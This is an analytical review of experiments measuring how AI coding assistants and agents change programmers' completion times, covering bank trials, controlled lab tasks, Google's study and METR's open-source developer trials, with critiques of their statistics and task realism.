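| Python proficiency | Minutes without Copilot | Minutes with Copilot | Minutes saved | Time reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
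| Beginner or novice | 20.07 | 9.58 | 10.5 | 52% |
| Intermediate | 28.60 | 16.70 | 11.9 | 42% |
| Advanced or expert | 39.82 | 23.70 | 16.1 | 40% |

*Echoes of AI* cites the experiment as showing that less proficient developers benefited most, which is true only in percentage terms. The table also shows, surprisingly, that beginners without Copilot needed only half as long as advanced programmers. One likely reason is that each group's average covers only the problems that group solved. Participants also rated their own proficiency. The beginners' results are based on just 26 reports, and the paper's claim that Copilot helped most on hard problems is based on ten. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about which engineers or problems benefit most.

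One question each week tested security, and these two questions were closer to application work. The first asked for a function that hashes a password, turning it into a string that an attacker cannot easily reverse. Participants had to use a particular library function and add a random value (a salt) to make such attacks harder. The second asked for a small web service that runs functions on request, and a good solution had to check each command before running it. Some participants found the password question difficult to understand or implement, and it received fewer attempts.

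SonarQube reported vulnerabilities in only one case, so the experiment could not compare the security of code written with and without Copilot. Chatterjee and colleagues nevertheless suggest that Copilot introduced no major security issues. The scan is poor evidence for this because it found almost nothing in either condition, and they explain that such short solutions left little room for bugs or vulnerabilities. They recommend "a project-style task, reflecting a more concrete development goal" for any repeat of the experiment.

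The experiment supports the narrower claim that, in mid-2023, ANZ engineers who finished short Python problems did so considerably faster with Copilot, and that their code was probably no worse. More than three quarters of the problems were easy or very easy, and the exact amount of time saved is uncertain. The trial's only published evidence on the engineers' wider use of Copilot comes from surveys in the first two weeks, in which the typical respondent thought that the same code would have taken "a bit more time" without it.

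### From the trial to the whole bank

Chatterjee and colleagues recommended that ANZ adopt Copilot, subject to further security analysis, and about 1,000 engineers were using it by the time they wrote the paper. Co-author Tim Hogarth was also the bank's chief technology officer. He hoped to reach 3,000 engineers by the end of the financial year, according to *ANZ targets 3000 engineers to use GitHub Copilot*, an article on the Australian technology news site iTnews.

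Hogarth described the test tasks as "artificial programming problems" but expected the tool to help all the bank's engineers bring products to market faster. Hogarth also suggested that a six-minute task might now take as little as 60 seconds, a reduction of 83%, which is about twice what the experiment found. The article mentions about 105 different problems, but the paper describes 12. The larger number may be the number of participants, reported by mistake.

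By July 2024, the benefits were uneven. At an event organised by GitHub, which sells Copilot, Hogarth said that some engineers used it very actively while many others still did not turn to it first. According to iTnews' *ANZ examines uneven benefits from AI-augmented coding*, a few specialised teams had got little value from it, and the bank did not know whether the cause was "the technology, the team or the nature of the problem". ANZ had not settled on how to measure Copilot's total value. Hogarth said people in the original trial had been enthusiastic, but not everyone in the wider rollout was ready to change how they worked. The bank responded with training and coaching.

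It would have been hard to predict this from the experiment, because every participant worked on the same twelve problems. A specialised team with an old system and an unusual programming language would have done the same Python exercises as everyone else, and might well have done them faster with Copilot.

In November 2024, ANZ's chief executive, Shayne Elliott, told investors that AI had written more than 7% of the bank's code in the previous six months (Cyber Daily, *7% of ANZ banking code over last 6 months is AI-generated*, 2024). A tool that wrote 7% of the code is unlikely to have cut the bank's total coding time by anything like 42%, even though an assistant can also save time by explaining code or finding mistakes.

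*A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning* (Maier, Gunzenhäuser and colleagues, 2026) combined 14 productivity studies published between 2022 and 2025. It found a large average gain in laboratory experiments but small gains, statistically indistinguishable from zero, in companies and open-source projects. The studies differ in much besides their tasks, so the gap does not measure how much the choice of task matters.

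### Westpac's 46%

Westpac, another large Australian bank, announced a similar result in 2023. It randomly divided 60 engineers into four groups. One group coded by hand, and the other three used AI tools from Microsoft, Amazon and OpenAI after three or four hours of practice. Over several days, everyone worked on the same seven tasks in various programming languages. iTnews' *Westpac sees 46 percent productivity gain from AI coding experiment* mentions extracting and exporting data, transforming data and writing unit tests. These sound more like small pieces of office programming than contest problems.

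Information Age's *Westpac says AI boosted coding productivity* drew on a LinkedIn post by the bank's chief technology officer, David Walker, who wrote that each team had "the exact same challenges". Neither article includes the wording of a task, a time limit, or Westpac's criteria for judging a task complete. It is also unclear whether the engineers wrote each program from scratch or had to work with existing code, and therefore how closely the tasks resembled application work.

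The meaning of the 46% is also unclear. If it means 46% less time, the AI groups worked at 1.85 times the speed of the control group. If it means 46% more work per hour, they needed 32% less time. Walker also said the hand-coders took on average three and a half times as long as the others, which would mean the others needed 71% less time. These figures cannot all describe the same average, and neither article reconciles them.

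If the four groups were equal, only 15 people worked without AI. If the 46% is a time reduction and people's times varied as much as in the earlier calculations, with a standard deviation of 0.5 on the log scale, the 95% confidence interval would run from a 28% to a 60% reduction. Averaging over seven tasks might narrow it somewhat, but Westpac's 46% could easily be close to ANZ's 42% by coincidence. Westpac's scans also showed no loss of code quality with AI. ANZ's experience with short exercises suggests that this may mean little if the tasks required only small amounts of code.

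### Later experiments with short problems

A later experiment with students gives a better picture of how the benefit changes with a problem's difficulty than either bank's trial, neither of which is reliable on this point. Bergh and Vassar (2026), in *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT*, gave computer science students, nearly all with a year or less of experience in C, 30 minutes to solve three increasingly difficult C problems. One group could use ChatGPT with GPT-4.5, a model from early 2025, and the other could use Google search without its AI features. The analysis covered 55 students, but the recordings provided times for only 54.

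| Problem | Minutes without AI | Minutes with ChatGPT | Change in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 3.9 | 4.0 | +3% |
| Second | 8.8 | 6.4 | −27% |
| Third | 11.4 | 5.9 | −48% |
| All three | 24.1 | 16.4 | −32% |

One would expect this pattern if prompting and checking take a few minutes however easy the problem is. It also means that the experimenters could have obtained almost any result between zero and 48% by choosing different problems. The true time saving may be larger than these times suggest, because the ChatGPT group also completed more of the work, earning 89% of the available points against 69% for the group without AI.

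However, the students with ChatGPT remembered less about the problems and their own solutions. They scored 41% on a quiz immediately afterwards, compared with 53% for the other group, and the gap was still there two days later. Forgetting doesn't matter in an algorithmic challenge, because nobody will return to the code, but an application programmer who can't remember how a change works may have to study it again when it goes wrong.

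An experiment at the software company SAP allows a comparison between short tasks and ordinary work by the same people. Brandebusemeyer, Schimmer and Arnrich (2025), in *Developers' Experience with Generative AI*, recruited 22 professionals for two sessions of six short tasks. The programming tasks came from HumanEval-X, a benchmark of small problems, and included writing, debugging, documenting and testing code. Other tasks involved summarising or brainstorming. Half the participants did the first session without Copilot, and everyone used it in the second.

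The researchers found no significant difference in task times between the two groups or between the two sessions. They then pooled all the tasks and sorted them by how participants had used Copilot. Tasks in which people used only code suggestions or only chat took roughly 36% less time than those without Copilot. Tasks in which people used both took about 20% less time, but this difference was not statistically significant. The 36% figure is weaker evidence than a comparison between randomly assigned conditions would be, because participants chose how to use the assistant, and someone whose task was going badly may have tried both features for that reason.

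Between the two sessions, the participants logged 445 tasks over three normal working days and used AI for about 27% of them. In the short tasks, using either suggestions or chat was associated with lower perceived workload. In their ordinary work, participants reported higher mental load when they used AI, although they felt more productive. The two measures came from different questionnaires, and people may have used AI for their harder tasks. Even so, the difference is a reason not to assume that an assistant that lowers perceived workload in short exercises will do the same in a day's work. Brandebusemeyer, Zunic and colleagues (2026), in *Developers' Experience with Generative AI Beyond Productivity Assessment*, attribute the extra load in development-heavy work to the interaction with the AI itself.

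Some experimenters take their problems directly from LeetCode. *Do Comments and Expertise Still Matter?* (2025), an experiment on whether programmers adopt AI-written code, used five LeetCode problems because the site's popularity makes its questions more likely to be clear and correct. That popularity also raises the risk of contamination, where a model has already seen the solutions in training. One of the five problems, finding the length of the longest stretch of correctly matched brackets in a string, has many published solutions.

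### Experiments with coding agents

Most of these results come from experiments with code completion or chat. The SAP participants could switch to Copilot's agent mode, but Copilot started in the mode for asking questions. RealHumanEval, a 2024 experiment with short problems, offered either completions or a chat window.

Luo, Ni and colleagues (2025), in *CentaurEval*, did test a coding agent, but they first had to make their problems less like algorithmic challenges. They added vague requirements, diagrams, poorly documented old code and repetitive set-up work to basic algorithmic problems, and kept only tasks that leading models almost never solved alone. Forty-five students and recent graduates who regularly used coding agents each attempted two tasks by themselves and two with Copilot's agent mode. The agent ran Claude Sonnet 4, which was among the leading models that agent mode supported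 in late July 2025.

The participants solved 17 of 90 tasks without the agent and 28 of 90 with it, while the agent alone solved fewer than 1%. Mean time fell by only 13%, from 3,203 to 2,791 seconds. Most attempts failed, and each failure counted as a full hour, so the mean reflects how often people succeeded more than how quickly they worked.

The published averages imply that a solved task took about 25 minutes without the agent and 17 with it, a reduction of a third. Each of these times is almost the same for easy, medium and hard tasks, which is odd, since harder tasks normally take longer. The success rates are a better guide to the result than the times. However, these rates can't show how much an agent helps with typical short problems, because Luo and colleagues deliberately excluded problems the agent could solve alone. They acknowledge that better agents may also come to solve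 the remaining tasks without help.

A more recent experiment, *(Im)Paired Programming* (Balepur, Baumler and colleagues, 2026), had 54 students build a small website game instead of solving algorithmic problems. It compared an agent with a restricted chatbot rather than with no AI.

When a model can solve a short problem from its wording alone, timing a person who uses the model mainly measures how long they take to paste the question and submit the answer. Some researchers have therefore measured how much a person improves the model's results instead. In *ELABORATION* (2025), a study of competitive programming, human feedback improved the models' performance by 7.0% on average, with the clearest gains at the coding stage.

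## Experiments that set everyone the same application task

Experimenters who want realistic work but comparable times can give every participant the same small application task, so that differences between tasks don't affect the result. But they must devise a task with a clear end point that strangers can finish in an hour or two. Tasks have ranged from writing a program that turns one string of text into another to making a change across ten files. Estimates of the time saved range from 8% to 56%.

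### A server with a complete specification

Peng and colleagues, most of whom worked for Microsoft or GitHub, ran the best-known of these experiments in May and June 2022, just before Copilot became generally available. They hired 95 programmers through Upwork, a freelancing website. They randomly assigned 45 to use Copilot, while the other 50 worked without it but could search the web and use Stack Overflow. Everyone had to write a JavaScript HTTP server, a program that answers a web browser's requests for pages.

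The instructions describe a "toy" server that does not need to handle network requests. The program receives a request as a string and returns its response as another string. If the request names an existing file, the response contains the file's contents and their length. Otherwise it contains an error code, such as 404 for a missing file or 400 for an invalid request. Participants began with a skeleton project and twelve tests, which they could read but not change. Timing started when they received the project and stopped when they first submitted code that passed all twelve tests.

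In most respects this task is an algorithmic challenge with easy logic. The rules are complete, and an automated grader decides when the work is finished. HTTP is also an old public standard, so the training data of a model trained on public code will include many programs that do nearly the same job. The task resembles application work mainly because participants had to know or look up a protocol, read files from disk and submit their code through a repository.

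Thirty-five people in each group finished, taking an average of 71 minutes with Copilot and 161 without it, which gives the 55.8% reduction. The 95% confidence interval for the reduction runs from 21% to 89%, so the true speed with Copilot could have been anywhere from 1.3 to 9 times the speed without it. Four participants, all without Copilot, took more than 300 minutes, but the result held when Peng and colleagues excluded them.

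Ten people with Copilot and fifteen without it did not complete the task and the final survey. This probably did not create the time saving. If Copilot helped some weaker programmers finish instead of giving up, their slow times would have made the time saving look smaller. Five people in the Copilot group started without the tool because they had not completed the sign-up.

The payment scheme is a more serious limitation. Participants earned $160 if they finished within half an hour and only $20 if they took more than two and a half hours, and Peng and colleagues did not examine the quality of the code. The sensible strategy was to submit as soon as the code passed the visible tests, and an assistant saves the most time when people work that way.

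The participants' own estimates of Copilot's effect were uninformative. Those who had used it estimated on average that it had raised their productivity by 35%. Those who had only watched a one-minute demonstration gave the same average estimate of how much it would have raised theirs.

Other small tasks gave less consistent results. In *Expectation vs. Experience* (2022), Vaithilingam, Zhang and Glassman set small everyday Python tasks and found no clear time saving with Copilot. In a later experiment, summarised in *Echoes of AI*, Weber and colleagues had 24 people, only nine of them professionals, do three short Python tasks with Copilot, a chat assistant based on GPT-3, or ordinary web search. Participants met more of the requirements per minute with either AI tool than with web search. Results from an experiment this small can easily differ from those of a similar one by chance.

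### Tasks that begin with existing code

Paradis, Grey and colleagues (2024), in *How much does AI impact development speed?*, started from the toy server task but wanted one closer to the daily work of Google's engineers. In the summer of 2024 they gave 96 of these engineers an unfinished change of ten files and 474 lines to turn into a service that saved messages from an imaginary product to Google's storage system. The engineers had to write code and edit the data structures, the tests and the build files, which specify how to assemble the program. None of them had seen the files before, and they had to use the company's search tools to find Google's conventions for such services.

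Half the engineers used three internal AI features: one that completed code, one that adapted pasted code to its new surroundings, and one that changed code in response to a written request. The other half switched these features off. Engineers with AI took 96 minutes on average, 16% less than the 114 minutes taken by those without it. Others usually quote a reduction of 21% from the trial, which comes from an analysis of the logarithms of the times that also adjusts for differences such as seniority. Without that adjustment, the logarithms give a reduction of about 25%.

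The 25% and 16% estimates differ partly because taking logarithms of the times gives less weight to a few very slow people, and times varied more in the AI group. The 25% estimate is closer to the effect on a typical engineer, while the 16% estimate is more useful to an employer who pays for every hour.

The result is also uncertain. The unadjusted comparison was statistically significant (p = 0.038), but the adjusted one was not (p = 0.086), with a 95% confidence interval from a 40% reduction to a 3% increase. The standard deviation of log time was 0.69, above the 0.5 in the earlier sample-size example. At 0.69, an experiment needs about 150 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting a true 20% reduction. Google's trial had 48 per group, so it could reliably detect only reductions of about a third or more. Comparisons between small subgroups are even less reliable. *Echoes of AI* credits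 the trial with finding that senior engineers were faster with AI than junior ones, but the estimated difference in how much they gained could easily be due to chance (p = 0.71).

In *Echoes of AI*, Borg, Hewett and colleagues used RecipeFinder, a complete web application of about 2,500 lines of Java. From October 2024 to January 2025, volunteers, nearly all professional developers, worked on it remotely in their own time. In the first phase, they extended the recipe search to take account of time. People using AI, most often Copilot, ChatGPT or Cursor, submitted 39 valid solutions, and people working without it submitted 37. The median completion time was 30.7% shorter with AI.

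In this phase, Borg and colleagues put volunteers who already used and liked AI assistants in the AI group, and drew the other group from the remaining volunteers. This made people less likely to break the rules, but because assignment wasn't random, the 30.7% comes from comparing two different kinds of developer. The AI group included more Java beginners, which should have made it slower, but its members were also practiced with their tools, which should have made it faster.

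The times are also approximate. Almost half of the participants in the two phases did not finish in one sitting, so the researchers largely replaced those participants' recorded times with their own estimates to the nearest half hour.

The volunteers' comments suggest that AI may help people get a project running, a benefit that algorithmic challenges on practice websites cannot measure because they require no such setup. Twenty-five comments described setup trouble, such as problems with Java versions, editor settings or the database. Only one of these came from someone using AI, although AI users made up about a quarter of all participants. People chose what to mention, however, so a later experiment would need to test whether AI caused the difference.

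### An unfamiliar library, with and without hints

An assistant seems likely to help a lot when a programmer has to use an unfamiliar library. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, tested this with 52 developers who used Python at least weekly but had never used Trio, a Python library for programs that do several things at once. Participants had 35 minutes for two exercises. The first was to print a message every second while other functions ran, and the second was to retrieve records and handle any that were missing. A randomly chosen half could ask a chat assistant based on GPT-4o, a model from 2024. The assistant could see their code and write a full solution to either exercise.

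The AI group took about 23 minutes and the other group about 25, an 8% reduction that was not statistically significant (p = 0.39). These figures imply a 95% confidence interval of very roughly a 27% reduction to an 11% increase. The time limit may have hidden part of the benefit, because four of the 26 people without AI failed to finish the second exercise, while everyone with AI finished it. If the average counts those four at 35 minutes and each would have needed another 15 minutes to finish, the reduction would be about 16%.

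This may be partly because Shen and Tamkin gave both groups starter code, an explanation of the relevant parts of Trio and examples of how to use them, which left less to look up. An earlier pilot suggests that such details matter. Twenty people did the same two exercises, and those with AI were significantly faster. Nine in ten of them finished within the time limit, compared with six in ten of those without AI.

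Screen recordings showed that several people without AI had struggled with ordinary Python, such as how to format a string or catch an error. The researchers were interested in Trio, so they added hints about ordinary Python for the main study, and most of the difference in time disappeared. This resembles the use of artificial tasks that Hannay and Jørgensen recommend, in which a hint shows what the assistant was contributing. But the pilot was small, nobody was randomly assigned to receive the hints, and the two results are close enough that chance could account for the change.

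Participants also used the assistant in different ways. Some spent up to eleven minutes writing questions to it. Four participants had it write all their code and averaged 19.5 minutes. Another four repeatedly asked it to check or repair their own code and averaged 31 minutes. Participants chose these approaches themselves, so the second group may have taken longer because they ran into more trouble.

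Afterwards everyone took a quiz on Trio without AI. Anthropic, which ran the research fellowship behind the trial, gives average scores of 50% for the AI group and 67% for the other. Shen and Tamkin's paper also reports the gap as 4.15 points out of 27, which is 15 percentage points rather than 17, but the difference is statistically significant either way. The gap was largest on questions about finding errors. The four participants who had delegated everything scored 39%, while seven who asked the assistant only about concepts scored 65% and took 22 minutes on the task. Bergh and Vassar similarly found that students who solved short C problems with ChatGPT remembered less.

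Shen and Tamkin struggled to keep the no-AI group from using AI. In their first pilot, 35% of that group used it anyway, and explicit warnings only reduced this to about 25% in the second. They then switched to another recruitment platform and recorded participants' screens. If people in the no-AI group secretly use AI, the experiment underestimates its effect. This was less of a risk for Peng and colleagues in 2022, when ChatGPT did not yet exist and Copilot was not on general release.

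### Coding agents

These trials mostly measured the effects of completion and chat tools rather than coding agents. *Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers* (2026), a study of public code on GitHub, makes the same point about the productivity research it reviews. Luo and Balepur did run experiments with agents, but Luo's participants solved modified algorithmic problems, and Balepur's all had some form of AI. Fixed application tasks therefore provide little evidence of how much time an agent saves compared with working without AI.

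*Beyond the Prompt* (2026) describes an experiment that could provide such evidence if it had a second group. Ten developers with at least three years' professional experience with the relevant web tools added features to an application for running tournaments. All used Copilot with Claude Sonnet 4.6, a 2026 model. The second task was the hardest to integrate because it was the first that had to use the existing server code. Tasks 3 to 6 repeated its pattern of building a form, validating the input and saving it.

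Participants could run the tests at any time but could not read them, and they had to pass all the required tests before moving on. Hiding the tests makes it harder to write code that passes them but doesn't otherwise work. The repeated pattern makes speed harder to measure, because a developer or an agent can adapt the solution to the second task for the others. The average time saved would therefore depend on how many repetitions the experimenters include.

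Agents also make it harder to compare assisted work with unaided work, because developers are increasingly reluctant to work without AI. METR found this when participants held back tasks from its trial.

### Does more realism mean a smaller benefit?

A popular explanation for the conflicting results is that AI helps a great deal with simple tasks and much less with realistic ones. *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (2026) contrasts the toy server experiment with the trial by Becker and colleagues, in which AI slowed work on mature open-source projects, and attributes the difference to the complexity of the tasks. In *Vibe Coding*, a review of research on AI-assisted programming, Michels, Abu Ghazaleh and colleagues (2026) make the narrower conjecture that AI saves time on new code but saves less, or even adds time, in mature codebases. They add that no study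 they reviewed was designed to test this.

The four main experiments with fixed tasks do not show a steady decline:

| Study | Tool | Starting point | People | Change in time | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peng and colleagues | Copilot, 2022 | Skeleton project with 12 tests | 95, of whom 70 finished | −56% | −89% to −21% |
| Shen and Tamkin | Chat assistant with GPT-4o | Starter code for two exercises | 52 | −8% | About −27% to +11% |
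| Paradis and colleagues | Google's internal tools, 2024 | 10 files, 474 lines | 96 | −21%, adjusted | −40% to +3% |
| *Echoes of AI*, first phase | Mainly Copilot, ChatGPT and Cursor, late 2024 | Web application of about 2,500 lines | 76 solutions | −31%, median | p = 0.003, but AI use not random |

Of the two tasks with the least existing code, one produced the largest saving and the other the smallest. RecipeFinder was about five times the size of the files at Google, yet its estimated saving was larger. The comparison with algorithmic challenges doesn't support the simple claim either, since the 56% saving for the toy server exceeds ANZ's 42% for short Python problems. Lines of starting code are a poor measure of realism, and Google's engineers also had to deal with a vast internal system. But if we rank the tasks by realism after seeing the results, we can easily choose an order that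 fits the claim.

Even the contrast between 56% for the toy server and 21% for Google's task is uncertain, since a rough test of the difference gives a p-value of about 0.09. The trials also differed in much more than their tasks. Paradis and colleagues think the most likely reason for their smaller result is the participants, because Peng's freelancers probably varied much more in experience and skill than full-time Google engineers. They also mention the different tools. They do not list the task among the main reasons, although they deliberately made it more realistic. With only one pair of trials, nobody can tell which explanation is right.

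In the meta-analysis by Maier and colleagues, the average benefit was 0.73 standard deviations in laboratory studies, 0.19 in companies and 0.01 in open-source projects. This fits the claim that realism reduces the benefit, but laboratory and field studies can also differ in what they measure. Nine of the fourteen studies measured completion time, while the others counted commits (saved sets of changes) or lines of code.

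Measuring an effect in standard deviations can also make it appear to decline, because the unit depends on how much people's results vary. On the log scale, a 20% time reduction equals 0.45 standard deviations if the standard deviation is 0.5, but only 0.22 if it is 1.0. Results on realistic work tend to vary more, so the same percentage saving would appear as a smaller effect.

"Realism" covers several features, some of which may increase the benefit of an assistant while others reduce it. The comments on RecipeFinder suggest that assistants help more when set-up is difficult, and the Trio pilot suggests that they help more when developers have gaps in basic knowledge. They may help less when developers must follow unwritten conventions. A direct test would vary one such feature at a time. For instance, similar developers could add the same function to a new project and to an old one, with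 and without the same assistant.

### What a fixed task leaves out

Familiarity with the code is the hardest feature of ordinary work to reproduce, because a fair comparison requires code that none of the participants wrote. Fixed tasks therefore measure the work of people new to the code. Twenty-eight comments in *Echoes of AI* mentioned the languages and frameworks involved, often because the participants were unfamiliar with them. One participant, who had not worked full-time in Java since 2011, described ideas from more familiar languages and had Copilot translate them, which a long-serving maintainer would hardly need to do.

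A fixed task also prevents programmers from choosing their own work. Paradis and colleagues acknowledge that real problems often have no obvious or definitive solution, whereas a task for an experiment needs one. *The Work Behind Delegation* (2026) instead asked 19 people to bring work from their own projects that they could do with a coding agent for about 40 minutes. One added pages for comparing recommendations, and another produced figures for a research paper. The sessions showed what people delegate to agents in their own work, but their times cannot be compared because each person did a different task.

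Participants in these experiments also work without colleagues. In twenty-one comments, RecipeFinder participants discussed how much to improve or test the code, often because they did not know when it was good enough. One wrote that with a real client they would probably have discussed the desired performance first. Another normally asks more experienced developers before restructuring unfamiliar code. If these conversations and a code review added an hour to the Google task, and AI did not shorten that hour, the average saving of 18 minutes would be 10% of the total time instead of 16%.

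Most of these experiments also end before anyone has to maintain the code. In the second phase of *Echoes of AI*, however, Borg and colleagues randomly assigned new participants a solution from the first phase and asked them to change the recipe search, without using AI, so that it also accounted for cost. Seventy-five people succeeded. Those who inherited AI-assisted code took a median of 136 minutes, compared with 173 for the rest, but the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 90 minutes faster to 38 minutes slower. Automated maintainability scores barely differed between the groups, and tests covered about 70% of the code in both.

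This is reassuring only about large effects, because the researchers had 75 people in this phase instead of the planned minimum of 128 and could easily have missed a moderate benefit or harm. They randomly assigned who inherited which code, but the AI-assisted code came from developers who had preferred to use AI. They could adjust only for the differences between developers that they had recorded, such as skill in Java.

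The second change was also small, with a typical participant adding fewer than a hundred lines, so bulky code had little time to cause trouble. In the first phase, the typical AI user added fewer lines than the typical person without AI, 123 against 166. But four AI users submitted solutions with more than 2,000 new lines, while nobody without AI exceeded 660. The longest had 10,788, mostly comments, tests and a large styling library, which somebody would have to maintain for as long as the program was in use.

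In ordinary work, the person who maintains a piece of code often wrote it, and remembering how it works makes the next change faster. The quiz results from Shen and Tamkin suggest that AI can weaken this advantage. The second phase could not detect this effect because participants worked only on code that someone else had written.

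## Experiments on developers' own work

To include the advantage developers get from knowing the code, an experiment has to let them work on their own projects. Becker and colleagues did this at METR between February and June 2025 with 16 experienced open-source developers, and found that tasks took 19% longer when the developers could use AI. METR began a larger trial that August, but by then many developers no longer wanted to do half their work without AI, and the results are much harder to interpret.

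### The design of the 2025 trial

On average, the developers had worked on their projects for five years and made 1,500 commits. Each listed real tasks from their project, such as bug fixes and new features, and split up any that would take more than about two hours. They forecast how long each task would take with AI and without it. Each task was then randomly assigned to be done with AI allowed or not allowed. Because the list was made before the assignment, developers couldn't inflate the result by splitting a task into several smaller ones when they were allowed to use AI.

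When AI was allowed, developers could use any tool or none. They mostly chose Cursor, a code editor with a chat assistant and an agent, running Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. For the other tasks, they could search the web but not use generative AI. They usually recorded their screens, submitted each change for review as normal, and made any corrections the reviewer asked for. They then reported how long they had worked before and after the review. These times include the work of responding to review, which most experiments with set tasks leave out. The developers earned $150 an hour and, unlike Peng's freelancers, had no bonus to gain by submitting code as soon as it passed the tests.

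They completed 136 tasks with AI and 110 without. Since nobody did the same task twice, Becker and colleagues used the forecasts to correct for differences in difficulty. Their model is

log T = α + β × A + δ × log F + ε

T is the time a task took, A is 1 if the developer could use AI and 0 if not, F is the developer's forecast of the time without AI, and ε is everything the forecast doesn't account for. The effect of AI on completion time is e^β − 1. The estimate was that tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a 95% confidence interval from 2% to 39% longer.

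Without this correction, the average time was 34% longer with AI. That figure overstates the slowdown because the tasks randomly assigned to AI happened to be longer, with an average forecast of 116 minutes against 106 for the others. Dividing 1.34 by the ratio of the two forecasts gives 1.22, so the difference in forecast length accounts for most of the gap between 34% and 19%.

### Felt speed and measured speed

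Before starting, the developers forecast that AI would cut their times by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut them by 20%. Their forecast times correlated with the actual times at about 0.6, so they had a fair idea of which tasks would take long, but they misjudged the effect of AI. The experts whom Becker and colleagues paid for accurate predictions also misjudged it. On average, 34 economists predicted 39% less time, and 54 machine learning experts predicted 38% less.

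Domenic Denicola, one of the participants, maintains jsdom, a project of about a million lines that reproduces much of a web browser in JavaScript. Denicola did 19 tasks at weekends, nine of them with AI. Denicola found that getting an agent to write many similar tests was like a game, and more fun than typing them, but doubts that it was faster. Denicola's notes from the AI sessions record a lot of time lost to false starts. On the tasks without AI, Denicola coded without distraction in familiar files.

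This misjudgement helps explain how an optional tool could slow anyone down. Developers who knew when AI helped would have used it only then, and would have been at least as fast as without it. Becker and colleagues therefore list over-optimism among the likely causes of the slowdown. Some developers may also have accepted slower work because it felt easier. Despite several weeks of slower work, 69% kept using Cursor after the trial, and one said that working with AI "felt like less effort".

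More recent self-reports need similar caution. In METR's survey of technical workers in early 2026, the typical respondent estimated that AI had raised the value of their work by a factor of 1.3 in March 2025, when the trial was recording a slowdown. Most respondents had not taken part in the trial, and value is not the same as speed. However, METR looked closely at seven respondents who had claimed at least a tenfold increase in value on two or more questions. It found public results of the work for two of them and concluded that both had overstated their gains. METR's own employees, who are likely to know about the trial, gave the lowest estimates of any group.

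### Possible causes of the slowdown

Becker and colleagues examined 20 possible causes and found evidence for five. These were over-optimism, the developers' familiarity with the code, the size and complexity of the repositories, the unreliability of the AI's output, and unwritten knowledge about the project.

AI assistants help less when developers already know the work well. AI slowed developers down more on the kinds of task they rated themselves experienced in, and on tasks where they expected to need little reference material. One developer who had never used Git hooks, scripts that run automatically when a programmer saves or shares changes, estimated that AI had saved three hours. Another, the dedicated maintainer of a specialised part of a project, thought an agent had no chance of doing better.

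Unreliable output takes more time to check and fix when a project has high standards. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of Cursor's suggestions. Three quarters of them read every line of AI-written code, and more than half often had to make major changes to it. In the recordings labelled in detail, developers with AI spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up its output and another 4% waiting for it. Becker and colleagues also found early evidence that agents working alone could often produce the core of a fix in several of these repositories, but typically left out documentation or important tests, or broke style rules.

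Unwritten knowledge is the hardest of these to put in a prompt. One developer knew that an odd line had to stay because older data depended on it, but found this difficult to convey to the model. In Denicola's project, each new test should link to the bug it covers and reproduce the user's report exactly. The models missed both conventions, although the neighbouring folders contained many examples.

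Denicola also found that contamination, which usually improves an assistant's results, can make them worse when the training data is out of date. Web standards change, and the models tended to write code from outdated versions instead of reading the current text. Gemini 2.5 Pro kept adding a numeric constant for a new kind of CSS rule (CSS controls how web pages look) because older rules have such constants, although the current standard has none for the new rule.

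All this evidence about causes is tentative. It comes from interviews and from comparisons between small groups of tasks, and Becker and colleagues warn that the trial was too small to test so many explanations separately.

### Objections to the trial

Sixteen people is a small sample, even with 246 tasks. Becker and colleagues point out that several other analyses of the data also show a slowdown. But their confidence interval treats each task as a separate observation, so it mostly reflects chance in which tasks these 16 people did with AI. If the effect of AI varies between developers with a standard deviation of 0.3 on the log scale, the figure used earlier for sample sizes, the interval for similar developers in general would run from about a 4% saving in time to a 47% increase. That still excludes the 20% saving the developers believed in.

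The size of the slowdown is less certain than the absence of a large benefit. At this level of precision, a measured slowdown is statistically significant only if it is at least 17%, so if the true slowdown were smaller, any significant result would overestimate it.

Critics also blame the slowdown on lack of practice, since only 44% of the developers had used Cursor before. Becker and colleagues trained the developers at the start and found a similar slowdown among those with and without earlier experience. Leaving out each developer's first eight tasks with AI also made little difference. Denicola, who was new to agents, thought the training was sufficient and the agent was "just not that hard to learn".

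This answer is good if the skill takes a few days to learn, but weak if it takes months. Only one developer had more than 50 hours' experience with Cursor, and that developer was faster with AI. Becker and colleagues suggest that long practice may make developers faster with AI, or that people who rely on AI get slower at working without it. Either would make AI look better in a later trial, but only the first would mean that developers got more done than before.

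The setting was also unusual, since few programmers work mainly on huge, mature projects they have known for years. The researchers largely agree with their critics on this point. They write that their results don't show that AI fails to speed up most developers, and that large gains on small new projects or in unfamiliar code would be consistent with their findings. The two-hour limit also made the tasks smaller than usual and probably better defined, which could help an expert working alone as much as it helps an assistant.

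Several possible measurement problems mattered little. Developers reported their own times, as ANZ's engineers did, but for tasks with usable screen recordings, the slowdown was 25% based on the recordings and 24% based on the self-reports. Developers abandoned six tasks with AI and seven without it, so unfinished tasks are unlikely to have distorted the comparison much. Of 54 labelled recordings of tasks meant to be done without AI, three showed someone using it.

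Developers wrote 47% more code per forecast hour when they could use AI. If some of this was useful extra work, such as more thorough tests, AI hindered them less than the times suggest. However, the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.16), and developers who said AI had expanded their tasks were slowed less than the others. Several participants also felt that the experiment had led them to use AI too much, which may have increased the slowdown. Becker and colleagues are inconsistent about this. They conclude that people who used AI normally were slowed about as much as the rest, but one of their captions reports a greater slowdown among those who were experimenting or using as much AI as possible.

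### The follow-up and its missing tasks

METR recruited ten of the original developers and 47 new ones for the trial that began in August 2025. They worked on 143 repositories, some smaller and newer than those in the first trial, and supplied data on more than 800 tasks. Agents such as Claude Code and Codex were becoming common among open-source developers during this period. The results appeared in February 2026 in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026).

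| Trial | Developers | Change in time with AI | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| February–June 2025 | 16 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| From August 2025, returning developers | 10 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| From August 2025, new developers | 47 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Some people online presented this as an 18% gain in productivity. Bowley (2026), in *METR's developer productivity research*, objected that METR considers the data too compromised to give a reliable result. The 18% also comes from only ten people. Weighting the two groups in the follow-up by their precision gives an average of about 6% less time, with an interval from 16% less to 5% more.

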